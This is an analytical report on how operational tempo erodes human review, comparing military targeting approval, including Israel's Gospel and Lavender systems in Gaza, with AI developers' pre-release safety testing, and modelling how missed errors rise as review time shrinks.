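# Operational tempo and human review: air campaigns and competitive AI deployment

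## How targets are approved for attack and AI models for release

Before an air force bombs a building, its own rules require people to check what the building is and whether the law allows the attack. The companies that build the most capable AI models have written similar rules for themselves that require staff to test a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. These checks take time, and this report examines what happens to them when the work must go faster.

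In war, the pressure on review comes from operational tempo, the rate at which a force carries out operations. In an air campaign, this mostly means strikes per day. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. If tempo exceeds capacity, a force can delay strikes, find more reviewers or shorten each check. How easily it can shorten checks depends on procedural details, such as which steps a commander may skip and whose objection can delay an attack.

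### One building through the targeting cycle

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) is the US doctrine for choosing targets when several services fight under one joint force commander. In its six-phase targeting cycle, the commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides, units plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. Phases can overlap, and a commander may depart from the doctrine in exceptional circumstances. Only holders of a military access card can read current joint publications online (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025), so the rules now in force may differ in detail from the 2018 text.

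Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds missile parts. Any command, service or intelligence agency can nominate it. Analysts then open an electronic folder and record where the warehouse is, what it does for the enemy and which sources support that description. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *Target Development Standards* (2016) requires the command to arrange an independent review of the folder. If the folder passes, the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

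The next step is vetting, which means checking that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. The commander's staff send the folder to the intelligence agencies, normally the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite imagery. Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. The vote covers only whether the warehouse is what the folder describes. If an agency does not answer, staff must not record this as an abstention, and they must tell the commander or the officer who validates targets that the vote is missing.

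Vetting is optional. In the 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks analysts could easily have misidentified, or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy. If every target went to the agencies, they reason, the doubtful ones would get less attention. In the 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs are more insistent, writing that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated" and advising against forgoing it, though they also leave the choice to the commander. Even a vote against the folder's description does not bind the commander. Reserving vetting for doubtful cases is reasonable, but it works only if the commander can recognize them, and an old database error may raise no doubts.

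The instruction also gives a rough idea of how much the agencies can handle. A routine answer takes up to ten working days and an expedited one up to 48 hours, and a batch should hold about 20 targets unless the command justifies more. Now imagine a force that sends 100 new targets to vetting every working day. The number waiting at any moment equals the daily arrivals multiplied by the days each case takes:

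100 targets a day × 10 days = 1,000 targets, or 50 batches.

With the expedited deadline, treated as two working days, the figure falls to 200. But the agencies must still answer 100 cases a day. If they have enough people for only 60, the backlog grows by 40 a day whatever deadline the command sets, because a shorter deadline doesn't add review capacity. Forces ease the problem by vetting targets before a war starts, which gives them a "target bank" of targets already researched and ready for attack.

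The next step is validation, which checks that attacking the warehouse is lawful and serves the commander's aims. This step is mandatory for planned targets. The joint force commander holds the authority to validate targets and can delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. A military lawyer gives a recommendation before the decision. If validated, the target goes on a list of valid targets, with restrictions if needed, such as on the hours of attack. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. The warehouse is validated again when it moves from the planning lists to the prioritised list for attack.

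Vetting and validation are separate checks. Vetting establishes whether, for example, a building holds missile parts, and validation then determines whether the force may, and should, attack it. The officer and the lawyer who validate a target work largely from the target folder, so they may not notice a factual mistake that the analysts missed.

Planners then choose a weapon, and trained staff estimate how much it would harm civilians and civilian property. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders use the estimate to help make that judgment, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that numbers alone will not settle it. If the expected harm exceeds limits set for the theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Lawyers must be available throughout to give advice,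 and commanders at every level should consult them, but the commander makes the decision.

The commander, or a delegate, approves the prioritised list. If it has more targets than the force can hit in the period, planners draw a line where they expect the aircraft and weapons to run out. The unit assigned the warehouse plans its mission and confirms that the building still matters and that the coordinates are right. If it becomes apparent that the building is no longer a lawful target, the unit must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

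Months or years can pass between opening a target's folder and striking it. Under the 2016 instruction, staff are therefore supposed to monitor approved targets continually, and each joint force must set its own maximum age for the supporting intelligence. A target whose intelligence exceeds the limit comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. The review intervals in the instruction are long. Commands should review the target lists attached to war plans at least every three years, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend rechecking precise aimpoints every five years, in which time a warehouse can change hands several times.

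### Targets that appear during operations

The warehouse is a planned target, developed through what the doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Some planned targets have a set strike time, while others are "on call", meaning planners have prepared the attack and are waiting for the moment to carry it out.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that a drone spots on a road. Operators find the launcher, fix its position, track it, choose and approve a way to attack it, strike, and assess the result. Validation, the legal check and the estimate of civilian harm are still required, but they happen much faster and often with less detail, because under the doctrine a target is fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both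 sensors and weapons may complete nearly the whole sequence by itself, after what the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

Some targets in this faster process are designated time-sensitive, meaning that the joint force commander has singled them out for immediate attack because they endanger friendly forces or civilians, or because they offer a valuable chance that will soon vanish. The commander may accept a higher risk of mistakes in attacking them. Because time is short, the doctrine calls for doing as much of the thinking as possible beforehand, by defining which targets qualify, who may approve an attack and how much danger to civilians is tolerable.

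This reasoning doesn't fit the warehouse very well. The building will still be there tomorrow, though its contents might move. When a force hurries the check on a fixed building, it is usually because of the campaign's schedule, not the target, so the case for accepting more risk is weaker.

### What the software adds

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for the people who decide what to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urge commanders in the 2018 doctrine to automate steps of the targeting cycle where they can. Their examples are fairly modest: searching databases, modelling how damage to a power grid would affect fuel production, pairing weapons with targets, and passing approved target lists to the units that will strike.

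Newer systems also assist with later steps in the sequence. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for targeting, began in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. According to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), it now combines satellite images, other sensor data and information about enemy and friendly forces. It detects possible targets, weighs the available means of attack and presents a commander with options. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language.

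Under the doctrine, people still validate the target, judge whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, approve the attack and give the order. The software can produce candidate targets far faster than analysts could, but the number of people who can vet them stays the same. The software could also help reviewers, for example by flagging a target folder whose newest photograph is six years old, so its effect on review capacity depends on what a force builds it to do.

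The doctrine warns about data that nobody has looked at. A system may pull in weather reports automatically, and a planner may then act on an expired forecast without knowing whether a forecaster reviewed it. The same can happen with a database entry about a building's use.

### One AI model through the matching sequence

An AI developer's equivalent of targeting doctrine is its safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the steps explicitly enough to follow one model through them. Developers revise these documents often, so the names and order of the steps soon go out of date.

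When OpenAI plans to release a new model, staff first run capability tests, which measure what the model can do in areas where misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic. The 2025 framework tracks three such areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Automated tests come first because they are easy to repeat. When more certainty seems necessary, specialists run slower investigations, such as trying to get useful help from the model with a dangerous laboratory task.

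Staff compare the results with thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra requirements. In biology, a model reaches the "high" threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release, which may include training it to refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous answers and monitoring of suspicious accounts. A model at the higher "critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

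An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee decides whether to release the model, and the board of directors can reverse that decision. The company publishes a system card with the release, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Much of this process resembles the review of the warehouse. Capability tests establish what the model can do, much as target development and vetting establish what a building is. The thresholds then determine what the rules require, and advisers make a recommendation to a leader who has final responsibility. Testing by independent specialists most closely resembles the optional vetting by agencies outside the commander's staff. The 2025 framework provides for it only where OpenAI judges that a release calls for deeper testing and suitable testers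 are available.

The comparison is inexact in other ways. A system card mostly describes tests run before release, so monitoring a model in use is closer to damage assessment. An air campaign can overload its reviewers with hundreds of separate cases, while a developer makes only a handful of large release decisions a year. A developer that speeds up will probably have less time to test each model, but no visible queue of cases. A company applying its safety framework is also largely checking itself against its own rules, whereas a commander's lawyers apply law that the commander did not write.

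### Formal and effective review

Both approval processes can be completed in full and still fail to catch problems. A review is formal if the written rules require it, and effective if the reviewers have enough time, information and authority to change the outcome.

The second definition draws partly on research into how people supervise AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have the control to take it. They include available time among the organisational conditions, and warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is what ultimately matters, but it is hard to observe in a single case, whereas it is often possible to find out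 how long a reviewer had and what was in the folder.

In a variation on the warehouse example, the building became a clinic two years ago, but the folder still describes a missile store. The description looks certain, so the commander skips vetting. A lawyer gets ten minutes with the folder, correctly concludes that a missile store is a lawful target and recommends approval. The lawyer has made no legal error and the file holds every required signature, so the review is formally complete. But it was not effective, because the lawyer had neither a recent photograph nor the time to ask for one. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describes the reviewing lawyers as being in much the same position.

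Giving the lawyer a new photograph and an hour for review would help only if an objection could delay the strike until the commander had dealt with it, which would not require giving the lawyer a veto.

Approval rates are a poor guide to how carefully a reviewer checked the cases. A reviewer who approves 99 targets out of 100 may be rubber-stamping them or may be receiving excellent target folders. Distinguishing between the two requires knowing how many folders were wrong and whether the reviewer had a real chance of noticing.

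## Target banks that run out: Israel's air campaigns in Gaza

A target bank lets an air force do the slow part of its checking before a war starts. Once the strikes begin, the bank shrinks. How soon it runs out depends on target demand, a campaign's need for new targets to keep its pace. Suppose an air force enters a war with 2,000 approved targets, strikes 150 a day and approves 10 new ones a day. The bank then loses 140 targets a day:

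2,000 ÷ (150 − 10) ≈ 14 days.

After two weeks, the force can either strike ten new targets a day or find a way to approve targets faster. If its leaders won't accept the slower pace, the people who approve targets come under pressure to speed up.

Whether to hurry a strike depends largely on who sets the pace. The enemy imposes the tempo when it sets the deadline. A crew that has found a rocket launcher about to fire has minutes to act, and a longer check may lead to deaths in the town under threat. In other cases, commanders or politicians choose the tempo, for instance by demanding a certain number of strikes a day. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the strike were delayed by a day. The launcher would have fired by then, but delaying a strike on a junior fighter's family home may make very little difference, since he will probably sleep there the next night too.

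Choosing a fast tempo can still be right. In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation of Israel's military AI, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America said that the faster Israel destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. But unlike the crew facing the launcher, leaders who choose a fast campaign can slow it down when reviewers fall behind.

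### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Israel's air force has run out of targets in Gaza more than once. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Those who had served in earlier wars said that, at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value after about three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The magazine's totals for each war are consistent with their account.

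| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

These averages hide lulls and very busy days, but the pace in 2023 was still two to four times that of the earlier wars.

The Israeli military seems to have learned a different lesson from the 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon, in which the Post reports communication failures rather than a shortage of targets. Intelligence units typically did not share what they knew with soldiers in the field, so Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, and the Mossad spy agency built a common database called "the pool". Software later used the database to produce targets.

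In 2019 the Israeli army created a unit to produce targets, the Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers and its own AI tools. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, later said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine" produced 100 a day.

Kochavi's comparison is less straightforward than it sounds. At 50 a year, the army would have needed more than a century to collect the 5,000 or so targets it struck in 2014. The army will have found some of those during the fighting, but 50 must still be the figure for a slow year or a narrow category of target. Kochavi was also a strong supporter of the AI programme, and neither of his numbers measures how carefully anyone checked the targets. One member of the new division told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to investigate targets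 in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

### The first weeks of the war in 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 240 hostages. About two days into the war that followed, Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

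Ben Daniel's essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The essay accuses Israel of genocide, and the newspaper published its account well after the meeting, so the wording deserves some caution. If the account is roughly right, it is the clearest evidence that politicians chose the tempo. At 750 targets a day, even a bank of 5,000 would have lasted less than a week.

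The military's own announcements describe a similar rush. *Expedient or Reckless*, by the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, cites the military's figure of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. A military spokesperson gave a lower total, 2,687, for the first five days, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. About half of the 2,687 were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army hit these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said that every attack had a legitimate military target. Whatever the purpose of the strikes, the campaign set the deadline for them, as it did with the warehouse.

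When the bank ran low, the military used its AI tools to refill it quickly, which let the campaign continue uninterrupted, according to two people who spoke to the Post. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, says the military also apparently moved towards dynamic strikes, on targets found during operations, as it used up the ones in the bank.

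The most detailed testimony about how this demand reached individual officers comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. One, whom Abraham calls B., said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets, and that on days without enough high-scoring targets they attacked people with lower scores. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and neither man described a threat that had to be stopped by a certain time.

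A third officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. Since the army was able to stop for that reason, it could also have paused to let its reviewers catch up.

Circumstances did force part of this tempo on Israel. Rockets were a real threat, and senior Hamas officials usually go into tunnels when a war starts, so Israel may have only hours to hit them above ground. Elliott accepts the danger from rockets but finds it hard to believe that all the sites struck were active launchers. He thinks most of the 3,600 targets should have gone through the slower procedure for planned strikes.

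### What the Gospel and Lavender produced

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommended places to strike. Its algorithms searched intercepted communications, satellite images and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites, and produced coordinates. A former military leader told the Post that image recognition could find tiny changes across years of satellite photographs, doing a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vetted the recommendations, and a senior officer added those that passed to the target bank. +972 Magazine's sources said the Gospel also recommended the homes of suspected militants. An earlier RUSI analysis described a more limited role for such software, in which it points analysts to areas that deserve attention but doesn't produce finished targets.

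Lavender recommended people as targets. It scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

Human Rights Watch studied a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that the organisation believes to be Lavender or a closely related system. Developers train this kind of software on data about known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm identifies traits that the militants share and searches for them in everyone else. Because the training data includes no confirmed civilians, people who merely communicate like militants can score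 highly. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives. One source who had worked with the team that trained it said the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this, but did not confirm the tool's other technical details.

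The army needed Lavender because it had changed its policy on whom to attack. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, senior commanders were the only people officers bombed at home. The list held a few dozen names, so analysts could research each one. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, which put tens of thousands of people on the list. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He thought people should still decide whether to attack. But speeding up approval is not the same sort of gain as spotting launchers sooner, because approval is supposed to slow things down.

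### What the review consisted of

Three people told the Post that before the war, analysts had to confirm a proposed target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five people said a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

At the start of the war, the military cut the human-gathered intelligence required to corroborate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, according to two people familiar with the work. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Since before the war, the intelligence reports given to senior commanders had not shown whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so commanders could not easily tell which findings needed closer review.

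Abraham's sources said the army reduced its checks on Lavender. Intelligence staff first checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. Because of that result, about two weeks into the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without studying the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was male, usually by listening to the person's voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a female voice meant the target was wrong. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to estimate the civilian deaths before each strike.

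The figures from this testimony do not all have the same support.

| Figure | What it describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Time spent checking each junior target | One officer, B. |
| Male-only check | The only check on identity for junior targets | Several of the six officers, with no exact count; one person told the Post of a similar practice at certain times |
| About 10% errors | Share of a sample that Lavender had wrongly linked to Hamas | Several of the six, with no exact count |
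| 37,000 people | The most that Lavender marked at any one time | Four of the six |
| 15 or 20 civilians | Permitted deaths for each junior militant | Two of the six, one giving each number |
| More than 100 civilians | Permitted deaths for some senior commanders | Several of the six |

The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) carries the same six testimonies, which Abraham shared with the newspaper before publication, so it does not confirm them independently. The Post separately interviewed more than a dozen people, but many of them were also anonymous, and some may have spoken to Abraham too.

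The error rate is probably the easiest figure to misunderstand. It comes from one sample, taken at whatever threshold the army was using then. When officers lowered the threshold to get more targets, they added people whose scores gave weaker grounds for suspicion, and the share of mistakes very likely rose. The sample also tested only whether a person was linked to Hamas, not whether that person still had the phone officers were tracking. B. said most mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or another man, and checking for a male voice would not catch those.

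The 37,000 figure counts everyone marked, whether or not they were attacked, and it changed when the threshold for marking people changed. For comparison, US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at roughly 25,000 to 30,000 members.

The dates in the testimony are hard to reconcile. The army approved the automatic use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but E. remembered the mass bombing of junior militants ending after the first week or two. Another source said the list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until ground troops entered Gaza, some weeks into the war. The officers worked in different places and may each have seen only part of the campaign. B. described checks of 20 seconds, but the Post reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender. The 20-second figure is best read as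 one officer's account of how a particular kind of target was checked at a particular stage of the war.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One said that senior commanders were worth an analyst's time but junior militants were not, and that people had to accept the machine's errors in war. B. trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, since a longer review by furious people isn't necessarily better. But that is at least as good a reason to use the software as an extra check on human judgment as it is to drop human review.

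The estimate of civilian deaths could also be rough. One soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its software compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower with the number of people who normally lived in the district. If an estimated quarter or fewer remained, the building showed green and could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier was stunned, because the method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was dead. Human Rights Watch points out that power cuts and damage to the phone network made such counts even less reliable.

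### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects the central claims. It told +972 Magazine that its software consists of "auxiliary tools", that an analyst must independently examine each target, and that officers individually assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of every attack. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm.

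Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the software is used very early in the process. In their account, as summarised by Elliott, more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then examine its recommendations in a "target room" and sometimes send them back. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but, in his view, not its quality.

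Elliott doubts that the target rooms could keep up with the strikes. Mimran estimates that the responsible command had at most 50 lawyers, and from this Elliott guesses that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. The air force was striking 36 targets an hour. Because the figure of ten is a guess and some of the targets had passed legal review before the war, the comparison is better evidence that review was strained than that it failed.

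Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, attacked the whole argument in the comments under Elliott's article. He objected to basing an accusation of mass crimes on anonymous sources, and said the law does not require a lawyer to see every file, because commanders learn to apply the rules themselves. He also said he had reviewed thousands of files, had often noticed problems that a non-specialist would have missed, and had several times averted strikes that would have killed civilians. Cox may be right about the legal requirement, but his own record suggests that skipping the review can lead to civilian deaths that a lawyer would have prevented.

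The military and the officers both describe software that collects intelligence on people and buildings and passes the results to humans. Both also say that a person approves each target and that the military estimates civilian deaths beforehand. Elliott suggests that the military is describing how the process should work, while the officers are describing how people used it in those weeks. He also notes that the military has not explicitly denied the 20-second figure. Its statement that an analyst's examination "is required" describes the formal review, and would be true even if the examination lasted 20 seconds.

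That doesn't reconcile everything. Abraham's sources say officers applied one fixed allowance of civilian deaths to all junior militants, which they did not do if they weighed each strike individually. The military told the Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but the head of AI at Unit 8200 had described such a tool in his lecture eight months before the war. RUSI notes that outsiders cannot verify the claims about how long analysts spent on reviews without access to the military's systems.

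In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* reopened the dispute. Its title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage, the harm that planners expect beyond the target itself, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*. Some of the publicity wrongly suggested that it was the name of another AI system. Abraham made the film with Rachel Szor from interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence officers. It expands on reporting from 2023 to 2025, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The film adds witnesses, but much of the evidence still comes through the same journalist.

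Israeli leaders have called the film an invented story, according to Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), a translation of an editorial from the Guardian, which produced the film. The military denies that it approved strikes in which it expected hundreds of deaths, Elisha Ben Kimon (2026) reports in Hebrew for the news site Ynet. The Jerusalem Post makes the fair point that an army that calculates civilian harm may be trying to reduce it, for example by attacking from the side that faces open ground. It concludes that the real disagreement is over the limits on that harm, the reliability of the estimates and what commanders did when a strike came close to the limit.

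### Hurry and looser rules

Those limits matter here because a permissive rule can lead to civilian deaths even when the review isn't hurried. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. Suppose reviewers spend five hours on the case and get every fact right. If the rules permit 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, the strike goes ahead and the ten may die. If the rules permit only five, it doesn't. More time wouldn't change either result, but it could help reviewers catch factual errors, such as missing that the man left an hour ago or that another family has moved in upstairs.

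The limits appear to have changed a great deal. Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. A general who helped run the US campaign against Islamic State said the figure there for a low-level commander was typically zero. RUSI points out that US forces also used fixed numbers in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the practice was not new. But Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that no single number can be lawful for a whole category of targets, because the military value of each attack differs.

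In Gaza, looser targeting rules and time pressure reinforced each other. When the army decided to target every militant regardless of rank, it gave analysts far more cases than they could research by the old method. Fixed allowances for civilian deaths then saved time because nobody had to weigh each strike separately. When targets ran short, officers kept up the pace by lowering Lavender's threshold, which in effect widened the definition of a militant.

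Anger also played a part. All six of Abraham's sources said that the massacres of 7 October strongly influenced the army's policy, and one saw "an element of revenge" in it. An angry army might have loosened its rules and cut its checks even at half the tempo, so the death toll in Gaza is a poor measure of the effect of tempo alone. The lowered thresholds and the 1,200 added names are better evidence of that effect, because the officers gave the pace of attacks as their reason for both.

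B. also said that after the first week, the number of civilians his team could kill along with a junior militant fell from 15 to five. He said the lower limit made it very hard to attack, because the team could not bomb a house when the whole family was home, but the army later raised it again.

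## Time per decision and what a reviewer can catch in it

Whether a reviewer spends 20 seconds on a target or five hours depends partly on how many other targets are waiting. Review capacity is hard to measure directly because people disagree about what counts as a proper check. The average time available for each case is easier to calculate:

minutes per case = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ cases

"Hours" means the hours each reviewer works in the period. The result is an upper limit, since meetings and paperwork take up some of that time and reviewers may not spend all of the rest reviewing.

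### A worked example

This illustration uses invented figures. Twenty reviewers each work ten hours a day, which gives them 12,000 minutes between them. Five per cent of the target folders they receive contain a serious error, such as a clinic described as a missile store. A reviewer who spends t minutes on a faulty folder has this chance of catching the error:

1 − e^(−t/20), where e is about 2.718

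That comes to 63 per cent after 20 minutes, 86 per cent after 40 and 95 per cent after 60. In each further 20 minutes the reviewer catches 63 per cent of the remaining errors, so extra time always helps, but by less and less.

On a day with 200 folders, reviewers have 60 minutes for each. Ten folders are faulty and reviewers miss about 5 per cent of those, so on average 0.5 errors get through. When the campaign speeds up to 1,000 folders a day, reviewers have 12 minutes for each. Fifty are faulty and reviewers miss 55 per cent of those, so about 27.5 errors get through. Volume rises fivefold but missed errors rise about 55-fold, because there are five times as many faulty folders and each is 11 times as likely to be missed.

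More reviewers would help:

| Folders | Reviewers | Minutes each | Faulty folders | Share missed | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 50 | 55% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 24 | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |

If the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of folders, missed errors rise only fivefold. But this assumes the new reviewers are as good as the old ones, which is doubtful if a force has to find 80 of them in a week.

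The 55-fold figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If it takes 60 minutes rather than 20 to catch 63 per cent of errors, missed errors rise from about 4 to 41, or 11-fold. If a fifth of errors are impossible to spot from the folder, missed errors rise from 2.4 to 32, or 13-fold. The example also holds the share of faulty folders at 5 per cent. If the analysts who prepare the folders are hurrying too, and 10 per cent are faulty, 55 errors pass on the busy day instead of 27. Missed errors grow faster than volume in all these versions, but the exact multiple is not an established fact about air campaigns.

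### The formula and the real campaigns

Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza at any one time, and the officer called B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target. Checking everyone on the list at that speed would take about 206 hours, which the 20 reviewers in the example could finish in just over a day. At an hour per target, they would need 185 days.

This is a calculation, not a record of what happened, since neither figure holds for the whole war. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and consider the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They cite the Washington Post's investigation and emphasize how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

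Judging by B.'s own numbers, lack of time seems to be only part of why his checks were so short. He said he did dozens a day, and 50 would take about 17 minutes. Over a ten-hour shift, the formula gives 12 minutes for each. Other work must have filled much of his day, but the checks were also short because the army required him to confirm little more than that the voice was male.

The number of strikes in a day doesn't reveal how long anyone spent reviewing them. A thousand strikes in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign, would leave a single desk 86 seconds for each, but staff had prepared many of those targets long before. At an hour each, a thousand targets need 1,000 hours of review, which the 20 reviewers could have done in five days at any time before the war. However, staff can't do the last check, that a target hasn't changed, months ahead. If one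 desk has to do that for every strike, it has only 86 seconds for each.

### Do faster reviewers make more mistakes?

No public experiment has measured how many faulty target folders military lawyers catch at different speeds. The closest evidence comes mostly from medicine, where people also search images under time pressure and researchers can later find out what they missed.

In a pilot experiment published in 2015, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans (10 per cent) to 16 in 60 (27 per cent), and four of the five did worse at the faster speed. On the curve in the worked example, halving the reading time raises a 10 per cent miss rate to 32 per cent. That is fairly close to the experimental result, but with only five radiologists, the match could easily be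 luck. The radiologists Muroff and Berlin, quoted in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, warn against generalising from studies this small.

Time limits also made trainee doctors much less accurate in *The PERFORM Study*, which gave cases in obstetrics and gynaecology to trainees and AI models. The trainees' accuracy fell from 73 to 50 per cent. The AI models' accuracy fell from 77 to 68 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

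Hospital records seem to contradict the experiments. Stefan Lazic, a radiologist in London, took 57 scans on which a colleague had missed something and compared each with a similar scan that the same colleague had read correctly. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020), the CT scans with a miss took 25.8 minutes to read and the others 25.0, and neither this difference nor the one for X-rays was significant. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports on an American study in which scans with errors took longer to read.

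This is probably because radiologists slow down for difficult scans, which are also the ones they are most likely to get wrong. Records of normal work mix the effects of speed and difficulty, while the 2015 experiment imposed a speed on its participants, as a campaign does on its reviewers. The American study also found more errors on shifts with more scans, which is closer to what reviewers face when operational tempo rises.

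### Rare faults

The worked example treats reviewers as equally alert whether errors are common or rare, but people searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the trials contained one, and 30 per cent when only one trial in 100 did.

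Professionals also miss rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Detection can fall much more steeply when targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

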